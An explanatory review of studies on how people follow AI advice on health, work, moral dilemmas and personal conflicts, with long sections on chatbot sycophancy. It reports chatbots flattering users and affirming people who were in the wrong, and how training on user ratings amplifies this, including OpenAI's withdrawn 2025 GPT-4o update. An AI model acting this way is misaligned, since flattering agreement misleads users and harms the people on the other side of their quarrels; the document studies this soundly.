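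High stakes are a reason to check advice, but good advice will often prove sound when checked. For example, "See a doctor about that chest pain" is high-stakes advice that nearly everyone should follow. The trial did not measure whether people with more to lose asked a friend or a professional before acting, which would be a better test of how careful they were.

People followed AI advice most often for moderately severe problems and least often for the most severe ones, although 62% of those who rated their problem as very severe said they had followed it.

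The odds of following the advice were about 1.6 times as high for religious believers as for non-believers. Younger people and more experienced chatbot users also followed it more, while gender and education made no reliable difference. This suggests that experience with chatbots makes people less wary of them, though experienced users may also ask better questions and get advice that is more worth following.

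The researchers found no link between whether participants followed the AI's advice and its overall sycophancy, meaning its tendency to agree with or flatter users more than is warranted. When they examined five components of sycophancy separately, two were associated with following the advice more: flattery and replies designed to win the user's approval. This result deserves little weight because the researchers had not planned to test the five components separately, and GPT-4o graded its own conversations. Participants who were already keen to change may also have attracted more praise.

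### Records of what people did

Experiments that record people's choices tend to find less influence than the UK trial. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 people chose a pension portfolio, received an AI's recommendation and chose again. A person who started one unit further from the recommendation than somebody else typically ended up 0.925 units further away. If everyone moved the same share of the way towards the recommendation, that share would be 7.5%, compared with the 30 to 35% typical of experiments on advice. Explaining the recommendation made no reliable difference. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, AI advice did not change how much people donated.

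These results don't necessarily contradict the 75.6%. A saver who moves slightly towards a recommendation may honestly say that she followed it. Acting on one suggestion out of six is also easier than accepting a stranger's figure for how to invest a pension.

Researchers can use conversation logs to find people who copy an AI's words exactly. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Some users asked for complete scripts for romantic messages, including the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending them, and returned immediately for the next one. Others sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back to say they regretted it, with "It wasn't me" a typical complaint.

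Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had acted against their own values in this way in 0.018% of conversations, roughly 270 in the sample. The true rate is probably higher, because their method detects only people who come back to the same conversation and complain. Someone whose partner leaves after an AI-written text has little reason to tell the chatbot. The method also leaves out people who were glad they sent the message, so it can't show whether AI-written messages usually turn out well or badly.

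West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* asks whether information or advice from AI had led people not to see a healthcare provider they "otherwise would have seen". Gallup reports that 14% of recent users of AI for health information said it had, in a survey of more than 5,500 US adults in late 2025. HealthDay's *One in four use AI for health information* (2026) notes that 27% of recent users in the same survey said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit, so cost may partly explain why some of those who cited AI stayed away.

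KFF (2026), an American health policy organisation, found that 58% of people who had used AI for advice on their physical health later saw a doctor or other provider, while 42% of those who had used it for their mental health later saw a mental health professional. The others did not necessarily trust a chatbot over a doctor, since some will have had minor illnesses such as colds, and some may have ignored a chatbot's advice to get help.

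None of these polls can show whether someone who skipped an appointment avoided an unnecessary visit or missed a cancer, because that depends on how good the advice was.

### How often the advice was harmful

In the UK trial, potentially harmful advice was rare. Clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors rated thousands of examples of AI advice on a scale from safe to severely harmful. The researchers used these ratings to train a small language model, which checked every reply from GPT-4o before the participant saw it. If it flagged a reply, GPT-4o generated another.

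The researchers reviewed the flagged replies by hand and judged 0.09% of everything GPT-4o had written to be potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants, or about 1%, would have read at least one such reply. Instructions that stressed safety did not make potentially harmful replies less common.

The 0.09% figure is more likely to be too low than too high, because the researchers only reviewed what the filter had caught. The filter correctly sorted 96% of test examples into safe and harmful, but the test left out borderline examples, and the researchers had already removed those on which the experts disagreed most. Even before that removal, agreement among the experts was only slight to fair, which suggests that "harmful" is hard to define for everyday advice. The filter also can't detect when a reasonable-sounding reply rests on a one-sided account of an argument.

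A safe reply can still lead to a bad decision if the user leaves out a symptom or misunderstands the answer. The Oxford Internet Institute describes a randomised trial in which nearly 1,300 people read medical scenarios, then had to identify the likely condition and decide what to do. Rebecca Payne, the lead doctor on the study, warned that LLMs can give wrong diagnoses and fail to recognise when someone needs urgent help.

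The questions people ask at home can also be riskier than those in the UK trial. Anthropic found people asking Claude about medication doses, infant care, immigration and credit card debt, and some said they used AI because they could not get or afford a professional. A chatbot like GPT-4o seldom gives plainly dangerous advice about ordinary worries, but the trial is weak evidence of how an assistant without a filter would answer a parent's question about a baby's dose of paracetamol.

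### Whether the advice helped

Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires, about topics from mood and sleep to job satisfaction, into one well-being score. One unit of the score is roughly a standard deviation. Immediately after the conversation, people who had received personal advice scored 0.09 lower than the control group, relative to their starting scores. A drop of that size would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02, indistinguishable from zero.

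The early dip may have little to do with the advice. The researchers think that chatting about hobbies briefly cheered people up, and talking for twenty minutes about back pain or a marriage is usually less enjoyable.

People whose chatbot had their personal details scored 0.05 higher at follow-up than other people who got advice, but no higher than the control group. People who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who had not. However, the same was true for advice about hobbies, so people who act on suggestions may have been doing better anyway.

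The paper's title says that following AI advice "does not improve" well-being, but the trial compared two kinds of conversation with GPT-4o. If both helped or harmed people equally, the difference between them would still be zero. Well-being had returned to roughly its starting level in both groups by the follow-up, which makes a large benefit or harm unlikely. But both groups used a chatbot, so the trial can't show what would have happened without one. The control group had also answered the 16 questions about their health, work or relationships, which may have prompted some of them to tackle a problem on their own.

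The comparison between the two conversations is quite precise. The plausible range at follow-up runs from 0.07 below the control group to 0.04 above it, so any average advantage of personal advice over a chat about hobbies was tiny. A single conversation with a friend or a careers adviser might not raise a 90-item well-being score three weeks later either. Advice can also be useful without making people happier. For example, a man's back might hurt less on the stairs while his answers about his job and social life stay the same.

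The participants were ordinary adults who were paid to take part, and most had fairly mild problems, so there was little distress for the advice to relieve. In each group, whether or not it received personal advice, between 6% and 8% of participants moved into the clinical range on short tests for depression or anxiety during the study. This is decent evidence that one such conversation does not harm many people in the general population, but we can't apply it to someone in crisis who talks to a chatbot every night.

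The result also does not cover products built to improve well-being. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Flourish, an AI well-being app, among university students. The trial found benefits for positive mood and sense of belonging compared with a control group, though the gain in belonging was very small.

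## Trusting an AI on moral questions

People can often find out later whether advice about a sore back was good, but they can rarely test moral advice this way. If a man asks a chatbot whether he may break a promise to his uncle and it says yes, nothing that happens afterwards will prove the answer right or wrong. Even if his uncle forgives him, that won't show that breaking the promise was right, because people also forgive wrongs.

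People rarely need advice on moral questions that have agreed answers, and even professional ethicists disagree on harder ones. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program for giving doctors ethical guidance. A medical ethicist trained it by judging the possible responses to a series of cases. The program needed one definite answer per case, so it could not learn from two trainers who disagreed, and at best it would approximate the views of whoever had trained it.

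Researchers can measure what people think of an AI's moral advice and whether it changes their judgement, but without agreed answers they can't measure whether people rely on it too much.

LLMs' answers also tend to reflect less moral disagreement than people's do. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared several LLMs with people who had to choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. Minority choices made up 17% of people's answers, but at most about 6% of any model's. Someone who asks one of these models for a decision may never learn that other people would reasonably choose differently.

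LLMs seldom decline to answer moral questions. In *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, Ayad and Mitra (2026) tested four LLMs on 690 simulated requests for a verdict on everyday conflicts, modelled on cases that had divided readers of an online forum. None of the LLMs ever refused outright. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explicit verdict about 65% of the time, while the other three more often discussed the conflict without giving one.

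### The dispute over moral deference

Philosophers disagree about whether people should adopt a moral view on somebody else's word. Critics such as Alison Hills argue that deference stunts moral understanding. A woman who believes that eating meat is wrong only because her priest said so doesn't understand why it is wrong, and is no better prepared for the next moral question. But some defenders of artificial moral advisers argue that human moral judgement is biased and unreliable, so people who defer to a better judge will treat others better.

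Deferring to an adviser on moral questions is justified only if we know which adviser is the better judge, and that is hard to tell without agreed answers to check them against. The case against deference is weaker when a mistake would hurt someone else. A patient, for example, cares more about whether her doctor does the right thing than about whether he understands why it is right.

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) proposed a middle option, an adviser that would take the user's own principles and values into account. They argue that this would strengthen the user's moral autonomy. People can also learn from an adviser's reasons without deferring, even if they don't trust the adviser at all. So it matters whether people who take moral advice from an AI weigh its reasons or just adopt its conclusion.

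### How people rate AI moral advice

In the best-known comparison of an LLM with a professional, *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) tested advice from GPT-4o against advice by Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

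People may rate AI moral evaluations highly partly because they are well written. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations written by GPT-4 and by undergraduates, without telling them which were which. The adults rated GPT-4's evaluations higher. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes GPT-4's advantage to writing style.

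Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, 2026) tried to remove this advantage by giving GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate. They also used only dilemmas that appeared after the model's release, so it could not have learned his answers in training. Some of the columns in Dillion and colleagues' comparison may have been in GPT-4o's training data. In a pilot study of 187 people, readers who saw one unlabelled answer at a time found GPT-4's and Appiah's advice about equally useful. Readers who saw both side by side preferred GPT-4's 57% of the time. The pilot included a small panel of ethics scholars and clergy, who chose GPT-4's advice 55.5% of the time, a result that could easily be chance.

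These ratings show that people like the advice, which is weak evidence that it is right. Readers might also give high ratings to a column that excuses them.

### Anonymous text and a known AI

People are less keen on moral advice when they know it comes from an AI. In their main experiment, Meincke and colleagues randomly assigned 642 people to three groups. The first group saw only the dilemmas, and preferred to hear from an AI rather than a human expert 27.4% of the time. The second saw both answers with their sources, and found the AI's more useful 46.8% of the time. The third saw the answers without their sources, and found the AI's more useful 53.7% of the time.

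The seven-point gap between the last two figures shows how much the label matters, because both groups read the same advice. The larger rise from 27.4% is harder to interpret, because the first group said whom they would rather ask, while the others said which answer was more useful.

People also distrust AI moral advisers when their advice is identical to a human expert's. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*, Myers and Everett (2025) ran four preregistered studies with 2,604 people. In the first, 1,008 people in the UK read dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers don't find a group in hiding. They then read advice attributed to either a human expert or an AI. They trusted the AI less, were less willing to rely on it for other issues, and would put more blame on someone who followed its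 advice.

Participants also tended to distrust *utilitarian* advice, which recommends whatever does the most good overall, even if one person must die to save several. This was true of both human and AI advisers, once Myers and Everett controlled for whether participants agreed with the advice. Agreement predicted trust much better than whether the adviser was human.

People's ratings of anonymous text can differ from their trust in a known AI, because they can rate a paragraph just by reading it, but trusting an adviser means expecting its next answer to be good too. Myers and Everett found that when people agreed with an adviser's advice, their expectation of agreeing again rose less if the adviser was an AI than if it was human. They suggest that people treat good moral advice from an AI as more of a fluke.

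Some people also think an AI lacks the authority to give moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, participants questioned a robot adviser's moral authority even when its advice matched their own thinking. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer."

### Whether the advice changes people's judgement

Distrust does not stop people from being influenced. An experiment with ChatGPT three weeks after its release in 2022 used the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the *switch* version, someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the *footbridge* version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path.

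In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT several times whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers then showed each participant one of these answers and asked them to judge one version of the problem. People who read an argument for the sacrifice approved of it more often than people who read an argument against it, and in the footbridge version the advice reversed the majority's view. The effect was about the same whether the answer was attributed to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor".

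Afterwards, 80% said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. Many must have been wrong, because the judgements they said they would have made on their own still differed depending on the advice they had read.

The size of the effect is doubtful, however. Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. The people who remembered the advice may well have been those it had influenced. ChatGPT's answers have also changed since then. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that its advice on the two trolley dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, so a software update could change the moral advice people get.

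#### Reasons or bare recommendations

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used everyday dilemmas instead of trolley problems. One was whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the agreed $200 after finding a buyer who would pay $300. In the first experiment, 189 people read arguments for either the selfish or the generous option. Their judgements differed by about 13 points on a 100-point scale depending on which option the advice supported. Whether they thought the adviser was ChatGPT or a philosopher with a doctorate made no clear difference, although they rated the philosopher as more reliable.

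In the second experiment, 490 people first asked a chatbot for advice on other problems. It gave half of them absurd replies, such as recommending daily interpretive dance to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. These people rated the chatbot far lower than the others did, but its later advice on the dilemma influenced both groups about equally.

In the third study, 663 people judged a dilemma before and after the chatbot recommended the selfish option. Some saw good reasons for the recommendation, and others saw only the recommendation and a neutral summary of the dilemma. Both groups' judgments shifted toward the selfish option by about 8 points on average, with no reliable difference between them. Another group read absurd reasons, including that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at the lower price, and shifted about 7 points in the opposite direction.

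Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to moral advice if it "seems good enough". The experiment casts doubt on the idea that the AI's arguments persuaded people. But the reason for taking an extra $100 is obvious, and people who saw only the recommendation could have supplied it themselves. Some may also have wanted to take the money all along and treated the recommendation as permission. A harder dilemma, with reasons that people wouldn't think of on their own, would be a better test.

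Krügel and colleagues have since found a similar result in a trolley-type dilemma. In *Justification optional*, an experiment with 1,269 people, participants were no more likely to accept advice that came with reasons than advice that didn't, whether a chatbot or a human gave it.

#### Counterarguments and older adults

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond when an LLM argues against their moral judgements. In the study, 56 students and 74 people aged 65 to 83 judged the switch and footbridge versions of the trolley dilemma on a six-point scale. Each participant then watched a recording of ChatGPT producing an argument for the opposite view, read the argument aloud and judged again. 32% reversed their judgement in the switch dilemma and 37% in the footbridge dilemma.

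Older adults reversed their decisions more often than students did (39% vs. 23% in the switch dilemma and 41% vs. 32% in the footbridge dilemma), but the overall age difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Only 12% of the older group had ever used an LLM, compared with 84% of the students, so unfamiliarity could explain some of the gap. People who found the decision difficult were more likely to reverse it, but general trust in AI did not predict reversals.

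The experiment had no human-written counterargument for comparison, so it can't show that an LLM is unusually persuasive. It also had no group that simply answered twice, which would have shown how many people change their minds when they think again. A reversal could be small, since moving from "somewhat appropriate" to "somewhat inappropriate" counted as one.

Studies that compared AI with human advisers suggest that a person's argument is about as persuasive as an AI's. Wolff's dissertation found no meaningful difference between the two in four studies of moral persuasion. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) also found that ChatGPT and experts had similar influence in two studies with 1,925 people. Some decisions were hard to change, particularly those based on negative emotions.

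### A donation with real money

All of these experiments measured opinions about imaginary cases. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested a decision with money at stake. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of the prize they would donate to the Against Malaria Foundation. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision.

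They randomly assigned people to discuss the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, to discuss it with another participant, or to decide without advice. Everyone knew which kind of adviser they were supposed to have. The analysis covered 572 people, of whom 423 made a donation decision and the rest served as human advisers.

People rated the LLM as much more trustworthy than the human advisers (by 0.92 standard deviations) and its advice as more convincing (by 0.91). This seems to contradict Myers and Everett, but the human advisers here were strangers from the same online panel, not experts. The human advisers wrote about 65 words per conversation, compared with the LLM's 525, and were less likely to give facts about the charity or reasons for a recommendation. Only 64% of the people advised by a human believed their adviser was human, though the main results were the same among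 those who did.

The LLM's better ratings did not carry over to donations:

| Adviser | People | Mean donation | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM | 144 | £25.8 | £21.9 to £29.7 |
| Another participant | 150 | £28.3 | £24.5 to £32.2 |
| None | 129 | £30.4 | £26.2 to £34.5 |

None of the differences was statistically significant.

Maier and colleagues attribute the result to what the LLM recommended. When they asked the model to make the donation decision itself, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested an average of only £36.7, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.9. They argue that the LLM adapted to each user's perspective, so its advice resembled advice from the user's peers. It affirmed what the user was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

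This is a good explanation of why the two kinds of advice had similar effects. It doesn't explain why neither group gave more than people without advice, since the suggested amounts were higher than the average donation in any group. But the LLM named an amount in only 64% of its conversations, and may have done so more often with generous users. If a user says she is thinking of giving £40 and the LLM replies that £40 sounds fair, it has named an amount without encouraging her to give more.

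### Reported and observed influence

In the UK trial of personal advice, 75.6% of people said they had followed what GPT-4o suggested. But if a donor already plans to give £30 and an LLM tells them that £30 is generous, they could truthfully say they followed its advice even though it didn't change how much they gave.

People also have more settled views about giving money than about whether to push a stranger off a bridge in a trolley problem. Among people who got advice in the donation experiment, the amount they first had in mind accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in what they finally gave, according to a calculation from the published statistics. In the trolley experiment with older adults, the advice most easily swayed those who found the decision hard.

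The donation experiment was also too small to rule out a modest effect. The published ranges imply that, compared with no advice, the LLM could have changed donations by anything from a cut of about £10 to a rise of about £1. With groups of this size, researchers would detect a difference of £8 about four times in five, but would usually miss one of £3. A £3 cut would be a tenth of what people gave without advice, which would matter to a charity if millions of donors consulted a chatbot. The comparison with the no-advice group is also imperfect, because only people with an adviser had to state a preference before their final decision.

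An average can also hide changes in both directions. Three people cut their donations by more than £70 after talking to an adviser, and another raised theirs by £72.

The biggest difference between these experiments is probably who decided what the AI would recommend. In the trolley and laptop experiments, researchers chose advice that took a particular side, and Tamura and colleagues always chose the side the participant had rejected. In the donation experiment, the LLM could agree with the user and mostly did, so its advice couldn't change people's views much.

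Having money at stake does not seem to protect people from one-sided advice. Maier and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Leib, Köbis and colleagues that also used real incentives. Advice that encouraged dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether it came from an AI or a human.

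## How agreement from an AI affects conflicts with other people

When an AI agrees with someone about a quarrel, it takes their side against a person who isn't there to respond. This differs from telling a donor that £30 is generous, which is agreement about the donor's own money.

Suppose Daniel cancels on his friend Maya's birthday dinner an hour before it starts, and she stops answering his messages. He tells a chatbot that he had an exhausting week and that Maya makes everything about herself. He doesn't mention that he also cancelled last year.

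Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he was tired and cancelled on his friend Maya's dinner with an hour's notice. An affirming chatbot might reply that he was right to look after himself and that a good friend would understand, without mentioning how cancelling affected Maya. A challenging one might agree that tiredness is a fair reason to miss a dinner, but point out that the short notice left Maya with an empty chair, and ask whether he has apologised.

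If Daniel gets the affirming reply, he may become surer that he did nothing wrong and wait for Maya to get in touch. He also gives the reply a thumbs-up and comes back with his next quarrel. If the company uses his thumbs-up to train its next model, that model becomes slightly more likely to affirm the next person. Maya would have rated the reply differently, but the company doesn't collect her rating.

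If an AI challenges Daniel, he might also argue until it softens its reply. Anthropic found that people pushed back against Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the personal guidance conversations where people pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't. Pushback may cause some of that difference, but sensitive subjects could also make both pushback and sycophancy more likely.

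### Why training rewards agreement

Companies turn an LLM into an assistant partly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare or rate replies, a second program called a *reward model* learns to predict their judgements, and training makes the LLM more likely to give replies that the reward model scores highly. *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) reports that five leading assistants were all sycophantic, and that people tended to prefer replies that matched the user's views.

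Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a small preference of this kind grows in training. In their model, training multiplies the probability of each reply by *e*^(*βr*), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here *r* is the reply's reward and *β* is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Let *A* be 1 if a reply agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. Then

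change in the rate of agreement = covariance of *A* and *e*^(*βr*) / average of *e*^(*βr*)

with both taken over the replies the model would have given before this training. Agreement becomes more common if agreeing replies tend to have a higher *e*^(*βr*).

In the simplest case, every affirming reply to Daniel scores *d* points more than every challenging one, and training multiplies the odds of an affirming reply by *e*^(*βd*). If the model affirmed him half the time before training, it affirms him 73% of the time afterward when *βd* is 1, and 88% when *βd* is 2. Training changes the percentage much less when the model already gives one kind of reply almost every time. If it affirmed him 1% of the time before training, a *βd* of 1 raises that to less than 3%.

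Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, the models scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several replies and kept the one with the highest score, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the others.

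The reward models favoured the truth on most questions. But raters can't look up whether Daniel should have gone to dinner the way they can look up a fact, so the bias towards agreement could easily be larger for quarrels, though the researchers didn't test any. They conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, as happens with a thumbs-up button.

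In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI changed several things at once, so it's unclear from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

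### How often AI affirms people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) is the main study of how this agreement affects people. It examines *social sycophancy*, in which an AI affirms the user's actions, views or self-image rather than a factual claim. For example, if someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the AI answers "You did what's right for you", it contradicts what they said but still affirms what they did.

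Cheng and colleagues began by testing 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral on three sets of texts:

- **Requests for advice.** These were 3,027 open-ended questions about personal and social matters.
- **Conflicts.** These were 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were at fault. The readers had voted against the poster in every case.
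- **Harmful actions.** These were 6,560 statements about acts such as lying about when one had sent some documents.

Another LLM judged whether each reply explicitly affirmed what the user had done or planned to do. The affirmation rate is the share of affirming replies among those that took a clear position. For requests for advice, the models' rate was 48% above the human rate of 39%. The models affirmed 51% of the Reddit posters whom the readers had condemned and 47% of the people describing harmful actions.

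Cheng and colleagues summarise this as AI affirming users "49% more often than humans". Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* takes the figure to mean that an AI is 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm someone. But the figure seems to be a difference in percentage points, because the differences of 48, 51 and 47 points average 49, and a percentage increase can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, where the human rate was zero. If so, the models affirmed about 87% of the people who asked for advice, more than double the human rate.

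However, many replies took no clear position, so only 885 of a typical model's 3,027 replies to requests for advice counted towards the rate. The human rate was zero because the researchers chose conflicts that the forum had decided against the poster. A second group of humans would surely have sided with some of those posters.

### Three experiments on conflicts

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four dilemmas adapted from the Reddit forum. They read a reply that either affirmed their actions or agreed with the forum's verdict, and wrote a message to the other person. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it.

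In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI, which gave eight replies. The researchers randomly assigned them to an AI that affirmed what they had done or one that disapproved of it. The affirming AI endorsed users about as often as the leading commercial systems did.

Participants then rated on a seven-point scale whether their behaviour had been right or wrong. They also rated their willingness to repair the relationship, which covered apologising, doing something to improve the situation and changing something about themselves. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored, in points, if they got the affirming reply:

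| Rating | Imagined dilemma, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dilemma, source varied (801 people) | Live chat about a real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
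| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. For the live chats, the plausible range of the difference is 0.81 to 1.26 points for being in the right and 0.22 to 0.75 points for willingness to repair.

A one-point rise is large for a single short conversation. Cheng and colleagues report it as a 25% increase, which implies averages of about 4.2 with the disapproving AI and 5.2 with the affirming one, on a scale with a midpoint of 4. Willingness to repair was about 10% lower with the affirming AI, at roughly 4.4 instead of 4.9, so the people it affirmed still leaned slightly towards making amends on average.

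The effects were probably smaller in the live chats because people already had a view of their own conflict, while people imagining a dilemma knew only what they had read about it.

The messages people wrote to the other person showed the same pattern as the ratings. About 75% of people who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one. The affirming replies were also less likely to mention the other person's perspective, which may partly explain their effect.

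Neither a warm tone nor the belief that an AI had written the reply made a reliable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship, so friendliness alone doesn't seem to be the problem. People did trust a reply less when they thought an AI, rather than a human, had written it. The effects of agreement were stronger among people who saw the adviser as objective.

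### What the affirming AI was compared with

The AI in the comparison group disapproved of people's actions. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral group because they found that people often took neutral replies as quiet approval. The one-point gap could therefore mean that affirmation made people surer, that disapproval made them less sure, or both.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared an affirming AI with a neutral one. They created the neutral AI by adding a second step that removed any validating language from GPT-4o's ordinary replies. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the affirming AI did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or make them worse at taking that person's perspective, than a conversation with the neutral AI did.

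The results are mixed on whether an affirming AI makes people more certain than a neutral one does. After one conversation, 391 people rated the affirming AI 0.39 standard deviations higher than the neutral one for giving them confidence and clarity about what to do. In a three-week study of 1,364 people, those with an affirming AI felt more certain of their views than those with a challenging AI, but not significantly more certain than those with a neutral one.

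This suggests that a good part of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from the disapproving replies. If so, an affirming AI does harm mostly by not voicing disapproval. Daniel would be about as sure of himself as before he opened the chatbot, but a frank friend might have talked him into apologising.

Another problem with the live chats is that each AI took the same position whatever the person had done. Some participants had presumably behaved well, and blanket disapproval serves them as badly as blanket approval serves the rest. The experiment shows that people's view of a conflict changes with the AI's verdict, but because nobody knew who was at fault in those 800 conflicts, it can't show which group ended up with the more accurate view.

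### Whether people would have agreed too

The human verdicts on the conflicts came from Reddit, where readers may be unusually harsh with each other. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) found in *What's In My Human Feedback?* that Reddit users tended to prefer replies that took a critical stance and stressed negative consequences, while people in another large dataset disliked such replies. But Reddit users are not simply harsh, since they also preferred anecdotes and encouragement to practical guidance.

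Cheng and colleagues answer that their results held when they replaced Reddit's judgements with those of paid online workers. The donation experiment gives a fairer comparison, because its LLM and human advisers discussed the same decision in live chats. The LLM still affirmed people far more often than the human advisers did (87% against 47%), and Maier and colleagues found that open challenges were rare from both the LLM (0%) and the humans (3%).

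That 40-point gap makes it hard to attribute the whole difference to Reddit. But the gap probably overstates how much more agreeable LLMs inherently are, because the human advisers wrote much less and so had fewer chances to express approval. Donating part of a prize also wrongs no one, so affirming people who do it is less of a failing than telling Daniel that Maya should get over it.

The human advisers in both experiments were strangers. Daniel would be more likely to ask a close friend, and friends have reasons to take his side. The biologist Shaoshuai Meng argued in a July 2026 letter to Science, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, that the study's human judgements may not reflect real social life. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes Meng's point that humans "are also likely to behave sycophantically".

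In their published reply, Cheng and colleagues accept that no single human comparison is perfect, because people use the same AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They chose judges with no stake in the conflict because many people see AI as neutral and objective. They call it an open question whether close friends would agree with people more or less than strangers do.

A friend who always takes someone's side does less damage than a chatbot that does the same, because people know their friends are biased towards them and can discount what they say. But participants often described the affirming AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when it only echoed their own views.

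### When agreement is the right answer

Meng also warned that less sycophantic systems could seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use, and called for a balance between support and constructive disagreement. Some people who ask about a quarrel are in the right. A woman whose brother keeps borrowing money and shouting at her when she asks for it back may need to hear that she owes him no apology, and a lower score on willingness to repair could be a good result for her.

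When an AI agrees too readily, its agreement is very weak evidence that the user is right. Suppose that half of the people who ask about a quarrel are in the right, and that the AI affirms all of them and 51% of the people in the wrong, the rate that Cheng and colleagues measured on the Reddit posts. Out of 200 people, it would affirm 100 who are right and 51 who are wrong, so someone it affirms should raise their estimate of being right from 50% to 100/151, or about 66%. A challenge from this AI would be much stronger evidence, because it challenges only people who are in the wrong. If the AI affirmed everyone, an affirming reply should leave the estimate at 50%.

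Human advice isn't always better for a relationship. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) counts action-oriented phrases, such as "you can leave", and validating phrases, such as "that sounds really hard", in relationship advice from people and LLMs. People used about five action-oriented phrases for every validating one, while LLMs used about four validating phrases for every action-oriented one. An LLM that sympathises with someone about their partner may do less harm than a stranger who urges them to leave after reading a few paragraphs about the relationship.

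### Intentions, behaviour and repeat experiments

Immediately after the conversation, Cheng and colleagues asked people what they intended to do, but they did not check later whether anyone had apologised. Daniel may feel entirely in the right on Tuesday and still phone Maya on Friday because he misses her. The messages participants wrote are closer to real behaviour, but they were addressed to people in imagined dilemmas.

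The donation experiment is another reason for caution, because a mostly affirming LLM made no reliable difference to what people gave. But the experiment had no group with a challenging AI, so a more critical adviser might have changed their donations.

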